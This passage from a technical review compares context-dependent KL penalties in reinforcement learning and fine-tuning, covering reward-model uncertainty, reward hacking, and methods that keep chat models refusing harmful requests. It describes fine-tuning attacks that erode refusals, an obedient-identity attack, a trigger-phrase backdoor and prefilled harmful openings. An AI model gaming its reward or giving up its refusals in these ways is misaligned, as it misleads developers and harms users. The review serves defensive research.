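No run in the table uses the gate alone. The GARDO runs also differ from the uniform run in β and the resets, and the run in the last row differs in the diversity term too. Resets without any gate helped in several of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with language models. The diversity term adds more than half a point to HPSv3. In the run without it, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.22. This contradicts He and colleagues' claim that that run did not compromise the unseen rewards.

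The diversity term may also strengthen the anchoring, because it shrinks the positive advantages while the penalty stays the same size. The paper describes multiplying by the distance to the nearest neighbour as amplification, but the distances between images average about 0.2, so this step shrinks the advantages, probably at least fivefold.

A single value of uniform β is also a weak baseline. A straight line between the runs with β = 0 and β = 0.01 would put HPSv3 at about 8.6 for a spelling score of 0.91. GARDO without the diversity term scores 0.6 above that line, which suggests that the gate and resets together help. A few more values of β would have tested this properly.

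The "unseen" metrics include both auxiliary models, even though GARDO uses them to decide which images to penalize. Scores on HPSv3, PickScore and a measure of how well the image fits the prompt are better evidence.

On a second task, which rewards correct counts, colours and positions of objects, GARDO reached a proxy score of 0.95, the same as training without a penalty, while a uniform penalty with a β of 0.01 reached 0.81. HPSv3 fell to 9.27 with GARDO and to 6.73 without a penalty, but rose to 10.17 with the uniform penalty. He and colleagues also compared GARDO with a uniform penalty at the same β of 0.04, using a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, GARDO had a proxy score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 of 12.17, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for the uniform penalty. Tripling the length of the uniform run raised its proxy score to 0.90 but lowered its HPSv3 to 10.04. This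 comparison is the strongest result for GARDO, though the two runs also differ in the resets and the diversity term.

GARDO's gate depends on the finished image, so two images for the same prompt can have different penalties. The penalty is therefore not a function β(x) of the context alone, and the earlier warning about response-dependent weights applies. However, an image model builds each image in steps. Penalizing a suspicious image ties the model to the reference at every half-finished image that led to it, and other images may pass through similar ones.

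### Weighting the constraint by variance

GARDO's gate is a heuristic. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan instead derive how reward uncertainty should enter the constraint. They model the proxy reward R as the true reward plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ²(y), and maximize the average of R subject to

Σ_y σ²(y) · (π(y) − π_ref(y))² ≤ ε

If the errors for different responses are independent, the left side is the variance of the estimated improvement over the reference, so the constraint limits how noisy that estimate can be. Soft-SPIBB's budget also weights changes in probability by estimated error, but it estimates that error from visit counts.

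If the step is small enough that no probability reaches zero, the change in each response's probability is proportional to

(R(y) − c) / σ²(y)

where c is the average reward, weighted by 1/σ², which makes the changes sum to zero.

Suppose the reference policy chooses responses A, B and C equally often, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 1. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 2 for A and 0.5 for B and C. By chance, the model estimates A's reward as 3 and gets the other two exactly right. An update that ignores the variance moves probability from C to A and leaves B unchanged, so the average true reward doesn't improve. With the variance-weighted constraint, B receives 83% of the probability that C loses, and A receives 17%.

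Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the chance, over random draws of the reward model, that the new policy earns no more true reward than the reference. For any constraint that is quadratic in the change of policy, the risk is Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The signal-to-noise ratio z is the true gain of the update that the true reward would produce under that constraint, divided by the standard deviation of that update's estimated gain. They prove that weighting the constraint by the variance, or by the full covariance matrix if errors are correlated, gives the lowest risk. In the three-response example, this weighting lowers the risk from 19% to 8%.

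The risk is the same whether the policy has barely moved or has moved to the limit, so it doesn't measure how much the policy gains on average or how bad its failures are.

The benefit also depends on the variances being unequal and well estimated. In simulations with known rewards, where the largest variance was up to 50 times the smallest, the risk was 3.4% without weighting and 0.8% with weighting by the exact variances. It was 2.3% when the variances were estimated from five reward models and 5.2% when they were estimated from three, which is worse than not weighting at all. When all variances were equal, the two methods were identical.

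### What happened in language models

The theorem doesn't cover real language models, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. It requires steps so small that even the least likely response keeps a positive probability, but many responses have probabilities too small for a computer to represent. The researchers therefore tested two approximations.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses a penalty that multiplies each response's log-ratio by σ², the estimated variance of its reward. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, using ten reward heads to estimate σ² and treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. They chose β so that both methods ended at a similar KL divergence. The variance weights made the policies more consistent, reducing the share that did no better than the reference from 29% to 5%. The average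 true reward was 0.34 with the weights and 0.31 without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Six further comparisons used Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 0.5B as the policy. A language model gave each response a range of scores. The training reward was a random draw from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. Risk fell in all six comparisons, by 5 to 29 percentage points. But these experiments satisfy the theorem's main assumption by construction, because the errors are independent and average zero.

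The other approximation, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), keeps PPO's ordinary KL penalty but trains on (R − c)/σ² instead of R, so it changes the reward and not the anchor. Banerjee and colleagues built a reward model with 20 heads on Llama 3.2 1B. Each training run used one head as the proxy and the other 19 to estimate the variance. A separate reward model for the same instructions served as the gold evaluator. The table gives the percentage of policies that failed to beat the reference at each run's last checkpoint within a KL limit. "Minus variance" means training on R − 0.1σ².

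| KL limit (nats) | Pythia 1.4B, ordinary | Pythia, minus variance | Pythia, RAPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen, minus variance | Qwen, RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 21.5 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 24.7 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 4.7 |

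For Qwen, the gap at 8 nats is far too large to be chance. The precision of the smaller gaps is unclear because the paper reports 20 Qwen comparisons in one place and 60 to 69 in another.

The proxy was also very weak. On held-out pairs, the average head matched the human preference only 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Variance weighting may matter less with a good reward model.

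The paper reports only how often policies failed, not how much they gained. The KL limit is an upper bound, so a run that never reaches 8 nats still counts in the bottom row. RAPO's risk for Qwen hardly changes between rows, which could mean either that its policies improve reliably or that they stay close to the reference. But the researchers rescaled RAPO's rewards to the same overall size as the ordinary ones, which makes very slow drift less likely.

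With only five heads, RAPO's risk at 0.5 nats rose from 7% to 22%. The risk from ordinary training also rose, from 28% to 48%, even though it uses a single head and ignores the variance, so something other than the variance estimate must have changed between these experiments, perhaps the quality of the heads.

### Correcting the reward instead

The main alternative to a varying penalty is to keep β uniform and lower the reward where it is uncertain:

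r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response's reward instead of a single score. To predict which of two responses people prefer, the model averages the usual preference probability over both reward distributions. A response's uncertainty u is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

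They used this model to train Qwen 2.5 3B on conversations and compared the responses with GPT-4o's. The best win rate during training was 54.7%, against 49.1% with an ordinary reward model and 50.3% when the reward was the lowest score from five reward models. It peaked at step 960 instead of 640. Using the five models' mean score minus their variance as the reward gave 47.8%, no better than the ordinary model. With λ = 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

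However, the overlap is an odd measure of uncertainty because it also depends on how far apart the mean rewards are. Two responses with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1. If their means differ by 4, the overlap is 0.14. A response with a very high score therefore tends to have little overlap with the rest and a small penalty, even if the score is wrong. At λ = 10, the correction can favour such outliers over typical responses. The method worked best in this comparison, but perhaps not for the stated reason.

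Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, scale GRPO's advantages instead. Their reward model predicts a range for each reward, and the width of the range gives a noise variance for each response. The method multiplies the response's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. When the signal variance is 1, a response with a noise variance of 0.25 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 9 keeps 10%.

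In the paper's motivating example, a wordy response full of buzzwords scores 20, and a good, concise one scores 8. The group of four averages 9, so GRPO discourages the good response. The new weight would remove most of the wordy response's advantage, but the formula still subtracts the unweighted average of 9. Training would still discourage the good response because its score is reliable and below that average.

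Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but the paper contains no reinforcement learning runs. They tested only whether the reward model predicts ratings better on the half of the data where it is most confident. On one dataset, R² was 0.543 for that half, compared with 0.527 for the best competing method and 0.357 for a random half. They calibrated the ranges on data like the training set, so the guarantee may fail on the unusual responses that a policy learns to write.

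InfoRM, from Miao and colleagues, comes closer to anchoring. It trains the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In this compressed representation, hacked responses tend to lie far from the SFT model's responses, and a later version of the method subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with this distance. The penalty corrects the reward, but it also keeps the policy near the reference, with distance measured by features that matter to the reward model instead of by token probabilities.

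He and colleagues compared GARDO with a simple reward correction, training without a KL penalty on a mixture of 80% spelling reward and 10% from each auxiliary model. Spelling improved much more slowly than with GARDO. They report only the spelling curve for this mixture, so it isn't clear whether the images were better.

### When the two approaches coincide

If the uncertainty u depends only on the prompt, dividing the reward by u has the same optimum as raising β(x) in proportion to u. Subtracting λu has no effect, because it lowers the reward of every response to the prompt by the same amount. A developer worried about whole categories of prompts therefore needs a larger β(x) or a smaller reward scale.

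If the uncertainty differs between responses, subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward can change which response ranks highest. In the three-response example, the estimated rewards for A, B and C were 3, 2 and 1, with variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance leaves A first, at 2.6 against 1.98 for B. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance lowers A to 1.0 and puts B first. No choice of β(x) could do this, since a larger β(x) only moves all three responses back toward the reference. The small coefficient of 0.1 may explain why "minus variance" had almost no effect in the 20-head experiment.

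Banerjee and colleagues prove more generally that, for small steps, any quadratic constraint leads to an update in the same direction as the variance-weighted one if the developer adjusts the reward to match. With plain squared distance, the matching reward is (R − c)/σ². With a KL constraint, that quantity is also divided by the reference probability of the response. Dividing by that probability isn't practical for text, because the reference log-probabilities of 16 responses to one prompt typically spanned 56 nats, and the least likely response would dominate training.

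RAPO leaves out the division by the reference probability, so it is only approximately equivalent. The researchers measured the loss on 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, where they could compute every update exactly. When the reference policy's most likely candidate was 20 times as likely as its least likely one, the risk was 31.8% for the ordinary reward with a KL constraint, 27.3% for RAPO and 23.4% for the optimum. RAPO achieved about half of the possible improvement.

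### Errors that all the reward models share

Disagreement between reward models reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.3. The models then disagree by about 0.3, while the typical error is 1.04. A β proportional to the disagreement would be 3.5 times too small. Adding more models would improve the estimate of the 0.3 but provide no information about the shared part.

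Reward heads are especially likely to share errors. The ten heads on Gemma 2B have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and all take the same frozen representation of the text as input. If that representation doesn't distinguish a correct proof from one that merely looks correct, none of the heads can. The 20 heads on Llama 3.2 1B also share a single network, although training updates it.

Separately trained reward models can have the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that five such models disagreed about as much on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions and Chinese text, as on ordinary chat. Their own model's uncertainty rose on the unfamiliar material, so a model that learns its own uncertainty may detect some contexts that an ensemble misses.

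But no measure of this kind detects consistent mistakes in the training data. In another test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the preference labels. Their model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preferences. This is the correct response to the data. If human raters reliably prefer confident answers to accurate ones, every reward model trained on their labels will learn that preference, and comparing the models won't reveal the mistake.

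Optimization makes shared errors more important, because a penalty on disagreement steers the policy away from responses that only some reward models overrate. The high-scoring responses that remain are increasingly those that all the models overrate. In the earlier database example, if no reward model was trained on examples of deletion and all of them reward passing tests, they may all give the empty database a high score. The penalty would be weakest there because the measured variance would be near zero.

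The theory rules out this problem by assuming that the noise has mean zero, so that a different draw of the reward model would correct it. Banerjee and colleagues list systematic bias across prompts among the limitations of their method.

GARDO has some protection because its auxiliary models measure something different from the proxy. A program that reads text and a model of human taste are unlikely to make the same mistake, and the images that GARDO flagged scored very low on the unseen metrics. A language-model developer could similarly compare a reward model with unit tests, a fact-checker or a fresh sample of human ratings. Two checks that differ this much may be more useful than 20 heads on one network, though none of these experiments compares them directly.

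## Penalties that depend on how harmful the context is

Disagreement between reward models indicates whether a reward is reliable, but not how much damage a mistake would do. The methods that measure harm come mostly from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The typical worry is that a chat model will stop refusing dangerous requests after a customer fine-tunes it on new data.

### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

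Researchers measure this loss with the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and 87.9% after six.

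Harmless data can have a similar, weaker effect, and on two tasks nearly all the damage came in the first 10 steps. When the same model learned to summarize conversations, its attack success rate rose to 22.1% in those steps and to only 25.5% after more than 600. When it learned to write database queries, the figures were 13.6% and 14.9%.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety during fine-tuning as ordinary forgetting. But some harmless examples weaken safety much more than others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by Luxi He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients pointed in similar directions to those of harmful examples. Training on these raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

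Qi and colleagues think refusals are so fragile because they depend on the first few tokens of the response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when they started its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

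This also suggests how harmless data could do damage. A chat model tends to open ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training examples start directly with the summary or the query. Because the model assigns high probability to its stock phrase, the first tokens of these examples produce very large gradients, which may also disturb the refusal phrases. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the timing of the damage.

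### Scoring the training data for harm

An anchored version of supervised fine-tuning adds β times a KL divergence to the imitation loss. Let q be the distribution of responses in the training data. If the KL averages over the reference policy's outputs, the loss for one prompt is

−Σ_y q(y|x) · log π(y|x) + β · KL(π_ref(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

Apart from a constant, this is −Σ_y (q + β·π_ref) · log π, so the optimum is a mixture of the data and the reference:

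π*(y|x) = (q(y|x) + β · π_ref(y|x)) / (1 + β)

Suppose every training answer to some prompt is harmful and the reference policy always refuses. The trained model then gives the harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + β), which is 50% at β = 1 and 9% at β = 10. Lowering it to 1% requires β = 99. Using that weight for every prompt would leave almost none of an ordinary customer's data in the mixture, which is a good reason to vary β over a wide range.

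*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) comes closest to a risk-dependent β(s). The method gives each training batch a harm score, which sets the KL weight between a floor and a ceiling. The score comes from a judge model or a probe, a small classifier of the model's internal activations. One weight per batch is rather coarse. If the score is an average and the weight rises in proportion to it, one harmful example among 63 harmless ones raises the weight by only 1/64 of the distance from floor to ceiling.

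*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) varies the weight within a response. After each chunk of text, a guardrail (a model trained to recognize unsafe text) scores the safety of the response so far. Training then puts more weight on imitation in safe chunks and more on the KL divergence to the reference in unsafe ones. If the safety score V is the weight on imitation and 1 − V is the weight on the KL, the effective β is (1 − V)/V, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 9 for a score of 0.1. With the KL in the direction used above, the optimum in each state is V · q + (1 − V) · π_ref, so in a chunk scored 0.1 the model would follow the training data 10% of the time and the reference 90%.

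A developer who can score harm this well could also delete the harmful examples. The varying penalty has an advantage over deletion when an example is partly safe, or when its score is too uncertain to justify deleting it. Training on the reference's own behaviour in harmful contexts may also strengthen refusals a little, which deletion can't do.

Neither deletion nor a harm score helps much with harmless-looking data. A judge would give the summaries and database queries a harm score near zero, so the KL weight would stay at its floor throughout the run. Any protection would come from that floor, which is a uniform penalty. The 100 harmless examples that pushed the attack success rate above 70% would probably get low scores too, since *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that toxicity filters and safety judges are poor at detecting such data.

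The reference policy is also unreliable late in a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the state at token 40 of such an answer contains 39 tokens of harmful text that the reference policy would not have written. In the experiment with pre-written openings, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 57.0% of the time after 40 such tokens. At that point the penalty ties the trained model to a policy that often continues the harmful answer, so raising β there achieves less than raising it at the start.

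### Holding the first few tokens in place

Qi and colleagues therefore vary the constraint by position and use no harm score. Their loss for a training response is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log(π(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)))

where y_t is the t-th token, s_t is the prompt with the tokens before it, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the reference is the chat model before fine-tuning. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. They also derive the loss from a reinforcement learning objective in which β_t is the weight of the KL penalty at position t.

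The gradient is easier to interpret than the loss. It equals the ordinary imitation gradient for each token, multiplied by

2 / (1 + (π/π_ref)^β_t)

This factor is 1 at the start of training, when the two policies are identical. Once a training token is ten times as probable as under the reference, the factor is 0.02 for β_t = 2, 0.48 for β_t = 0.5 and 0.89 for β_t = 0.1. Training on the first few tokens therefore nearly stops after a modest change, while training on later tokens continues almost normally.

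The factor depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million slows training as much as a rise from 1% to 10%. An ordinary KL penalty hardly changes in the first case, as in the database example, so this loss is much better suited to protecting against rare harmful openings. However, the factor is never negative, so the loss can slow the learning of a harmful token but can't push its probability back down.

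The researchers tested three attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One used the 100 harmful answers. Another used no harmful content but taught the model that it was an absolutely obedient agent. The third installed a backdoor, so that the model refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. The researchers also trained the model on three harmless tasks. In the constrained runs, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 10 steps (a warm-up), because the constraint has no effect until the policies differ. The table gives attack success rates in percent, except in the last row. In columns labeled with a value of β, that value applies to every token.

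| Training data | Plain | Warm-up only | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | Varying β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 41.6 | 17.1 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
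| Mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 41.7 | 41.6 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 | 37.4 |

A uniform constraint provides most of the protection against the attacks that a varying one does. With β fixed at 0.5, the reduction relative to warm-up alone is 97% of the varying constraint's for harmful answers, 75% for the obedient identity and 81% for the backdoor.

But the varying constraint is still clearly better than the uniform one. It lowers the remaining attack success rates by a third to a half, or slightly more, and its accuracy in mathematics is 2.6 points higher. A uniform β above 0.5 might match it on safety but would probably lose more accuracy, and one below 0.5 might match its accuracy but would be less safe. If those trends hold between the values tested, no uniform β could match the varying constraint on both safety and accuracy. This is some of the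 most direct evidence for state-dependent anchoring in language models. However, it comes from one fairly old model, and the advantage in usefulness comes from mathematics, since β = 0.5 did about as well as the varying constraint on summaries and database queries.

Oddly, the run with β = 2 everywhere had an accuracy of 2.1%, far below the model's 25.5% before training, so this constraint did not simply hold the model at the reference. A strong constraint of this type can evidently damage a model while keeping its refusals intact.

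For the harmless tasks, the varying constraint adds almost nothing to warm-up. Warm-up alone lowers the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8% for summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for database queries, and adding the constraint lowers each rate by less than one further percentage point. The paper's main comparison is between constrained training with warm-up and plain training without it, which makes the constraint look more useful on harmless data than it is. For harmful answers, warm-up alone does not help, and the attack success rate is 29.1% with the constraint alone and 4.6% with both.

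Gemma 1.1 7B, the other model in the study, gave similar results under attack. The varying constraint lowered its attack success rate from 81.6% to 1.9% for harmful answers and from 83.6% to 9.1% for the obedient identity. Training on the harmless tasks barely affected Gemma's refusals even without the constraint, and Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's.

Constraining the first five tokens works because the safety training was shallow. Training Llama on examples that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal makes that safety training deeper. With this training, the rate of harmful continuations after 40 pre-written tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a standard set of ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The deeper training produces a better reference, but it doesn't replace the constraint.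 Plain fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers still raised the new model's attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 5.2% with the constraint and warm-up.

### Constraining fifty tokens of the vocabulary

PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), selects which tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. At every position in a chat model's responses to harmful requests, it subtracts the base model's probability for each token in the vocabulary from the chat model's. The 50 tokens with the largest average difference become the safety tokens. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the top ten include "cannot", "but", "assistant", "I", "or" and a comma.

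The researchers tested whether these tokens matter by changing their scores while the model generated text. Raising the scores of all 50 tokens by 5, which multiplies their odds against other tokens by 148, lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%. The same change to 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. A model this inclined to say "cannot" would probably refuse many harmless requests too. When the researchers banned the 50 tokens, 41.5% of attacks succeeded, only 8 points more than with no change. The model therefore still avoided harmful answers to most requests without using "cannot", "I" or even a comma. Raising the tokens' scores is an effective way to produce refusals, but safe behaviour seems to depend on them less than the researchers conclude.

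PACT then adds a KL term to the imitation loss at every position of the training response. The term compares only the safety tokens. Its target is the reference policy's probabilities, weighted by importance and rescaled to sum to 1:

target(v) = π_ref(v|s) · d(v) / Σ_v′ π_ref(v′|s) · d(v′)

The trained model's probabilities are not weighted this way, so the penalty doesn't quite anchor the model to the reference. It also rewards the model for using the most important safety tokens more than the reference does, much as the earlier response-dependent weights acted as a hidden reward. Suppose the reference gives two safety tokens equal probability, and their importance scores are 0.10 and 0.02. The target is then 83% and 17%. An untrained copy of the reference already has a divergence of 0.24 nats from this target, and the penalty reaches zero only when the first token is five times as likely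 as the second.

Comparing only the safety tokens also misses changes in their total probability if the trained model's probabilities over those tokens are rescaled to sum to 1 as well, because the penalty then depends only on their proportions. A model that made all 50 tokens a thousand times less likely, in favour of "Sure", would incur no penalty.

PACT addresses the problem that the reference is unreliable inside a harmful answer. At each position, it runs the reference once with the full prompt and response so far and once without the prompt, then mixes the two predictions. The mixture depends on how many safety tokens are needed to cover 90% of the total probability on safety tokens. A confident refusal needs very few, so a wide spread is a sign that harmful text may have distorted the reference's prediction. The target therefore depends on the state, even though the list of protected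 tokens stays the same.

According to the researchers, when the data contained harmful examples, an ordinary KL penalty over the whole vocabulary let refusals decay if its weight was small and stopped the model from learning its task if its weight was large. They tested PACT with four models, three tasks and data in which up to 10% of the examples were harmful. Attack success rates were between 5.75% and 9.27% on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and between 13.5% and 29.5% on HarmBench, another such set. Task accuracy was comparable to that of plain fine-tuning. Other methods weight tokens in a similar way to improve reasoning.

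### Risk scores for harmless-looking examples

A harm judge scores an example's content, but the damage depends on how the example changes the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure this change in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tune a model on harmful data and call the resulting change in its parameters a "danger direction". They get a "safety direction" in the same way from preference training on safety data. Moving the parameters along the danger direction made the model less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer.

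They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions from Dolly, a public dataset, and tracked its movement along both directions. The model moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. A reward model's rating of its safety fell from about 5 to 4 early in the run, when most of the movement happened, and then to below 1 as the movement slowed.

Some of this movement may have little to do with danger. Both versions of the danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning, as did the run they were used to measure, while the safety direction came from a different training method. Any two rounds of supervised fine-tuning might move a model partly in the same direction, for example by making it drop stock opening phrases. A direction from fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data would be a useful control.

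Their risk score, SQSD, computes the parameter update that a single example would cause. For each weight matrix m, it scales the update u_m and the two directions to length 1 and adds up

Σ_m (u_m · danger_m − u_m · safety_m)

The scaling is necessary because short responses otherwise tend to get high scores whether or not they do more damage. To a first approximation, and ignoring the scaling, the score is proportional to

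log π_danger(y|x) − log π_safety(y|x)

An example is risky if the model trained on harmful data assigns its response a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Even a harmless summary can meet this criterion, so such a score might catch examples that a toxicity filter misses.

SQSD ranks training examples rather than penalizing the model, but it could supply the risk signal for a penalty. A developer could raise β on high-scoring examples instead of deleting them. Computing the scores requires two extra fine-tuned models and a gradient for every example. The scores reportedly transfer between models of different sizes and architectures, so a small model might be able to compute them for a large one.

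The two-stage collapse complicates any method that sets the weight example by example. If refusals fail only after the model has moved a lot, an example that is harmless at the start of training may cause them to fail later. A score computed once, at the starting parameters, can't reflect this. The weight would also have to depend on how far the model has already moved, as it does with a KL controller.

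### Would better training settings be enough?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the damage from harmless data results from poor optimization. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update. With smaller or smoother steps, the attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, and the score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, a similar dataset, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the score also fell slightly. A third dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage, with attack success rates of 0.0% and 0.2%.

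They also tried averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. The table gives attack success rates in percent after training on Dolly. AdvBench contains plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

| Model and test | Plain | Tuned settings | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
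| Qwen 2.5 3B, AdvBench | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Phi-3 3B, AdvBench | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, WildJailbreak | 57.5 | 48.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, WildJailbreak | 83.1 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Phi-3 3B, WildJailbreak | 80.0 | 65.7 | 49.4 |

The objection is largely right about harmless data. The warm-up experiment with Llama 2 also supports it, since ten gentle steps accounted for nearly all of the effect. A test of a risk-dependent penalty on harmless data should therefore include well-tuned plain training as a baseline, because the penalty's apparent benefit may come only from correcting a learning rate that was too high.

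Tuning was less effective on disguised requests, where half to two thirds of attacks still succeeded. The comparison doesn't include the original models, so some of those failures may predate the fine-tuning. Tuning also lowered performance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points.

Parameter averaging gave the best results overall, but it is hard to see as an alternative to anchoring. Kim and colleagues describe it as a way to retain the original model's knowledge, which is also the purpose of a reference policy. The mechanism is unclear. Their formula is the same moving average that Zhang and Ba use for their anchor, but the best η was 0.25 instead of 0.99. With an update at every step, the original parameters' share of this average drops below one in a million after ten steps, so the formula alone can't explain why the averaged model stays so close to the original. If the code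 instead mixes in the original parameters directly, the method is a uniform anchor in parameter space.

Some uniform anchors of that kind don't work. A penalty on the squared distance from the original parameters lowered the attack success rate on Dolly only from 16.0% to 14.4% and left it unchanged on Alpaca. It also reduced the instruction-following score on both. The penalty is the same for a parameter change that affects refusals as for an equally large one that affects summaries.

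The objection is weakest for deliberate attacks. Kim and colleagues tested one such attack, the obedient identity, and tuned settings lowered its success rate from 45.8% to zero. But this attack contains no harmful answers, and warm-up alone had already weakened it in the earlier experiments. Against 100 explicitly harmful answers, warm-up did not help, while even a uniform constraint of 0.5 lowered the attack success rate from 89.4% to 7.2%. Gentler training steps can prevent accidental damage to refusals, but when the training data teach the model to comply, a model that fits them well will comply however gentle the steps are.

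## Penalties that vary by token, example and domain

Most methods that vary the KL penalty from token to token are meant to speed up learning, not to make the model safer. The rationale is that a uniform penalty holds the model back at the few tokens where it most needs to change.

### Adding longer numbers

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) tested this idea on addition. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, with each step written out in a scratchpad. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct sums of eight-digit numbers. Before this stage, it got 48.8% of such sums right.

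Most failures began at a few "critical tokens", where the model copied a number to the next line and left out a digit, as if the number had only seven. An error there always led to a wrong sum. The pretrained model was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, so the researchers multiplied the log-ratio in each state by J(s)^k, where

J(s) = (H_max − H_ref(s)) / H_max

H_ref(s) is the entropy of the reference policy's next-token distribution, and H_max is its maximum possible value. J(s) is 1 when the reference policy puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token equal probability. The main experiment used a penalty weight of β(s) = 5 · J(s)^150.

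The large exponent keeps the weight close to either its full value or zero for most values of J. At critical tokens, J was about 0.13 lower than elsewhere. The weight stays at 86% of its full value when J is 0.999 but falls to a billionth of it when J is 0.87.

The model learned faster with this penalty than with a uniform one. Under the uniform penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back toward its starting value. But when Vassoyan and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine random seeds and a range of exponents, the advantage was slight and the error margins were wide. Performance dropped sharply at k = 10,000, where even a token with J = 0.999 keeps 0.005% of its penalty weight. This suggests the penalty on ordinary tokens was useful. The comparison doesn't show whether a smaller uniform β would have worked as well.

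The researchers acknowledge that the method also protects confident mistakes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes more generally that low entropy means a model's text is predictable to the model, not that it is correct.

### Knowledge tokens and reasoning tokens

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to much larger models. Its method, Archer, ranks the tokens of each response by the entropy of the distribution that produced them, then treats the top fifth as reasoning tokens and the rest as knowledge tokens. In the paper's samples, high-entropy tokens were mostly words that connect steps of an argument, while low-entropy tokens mostly completed facts or words.

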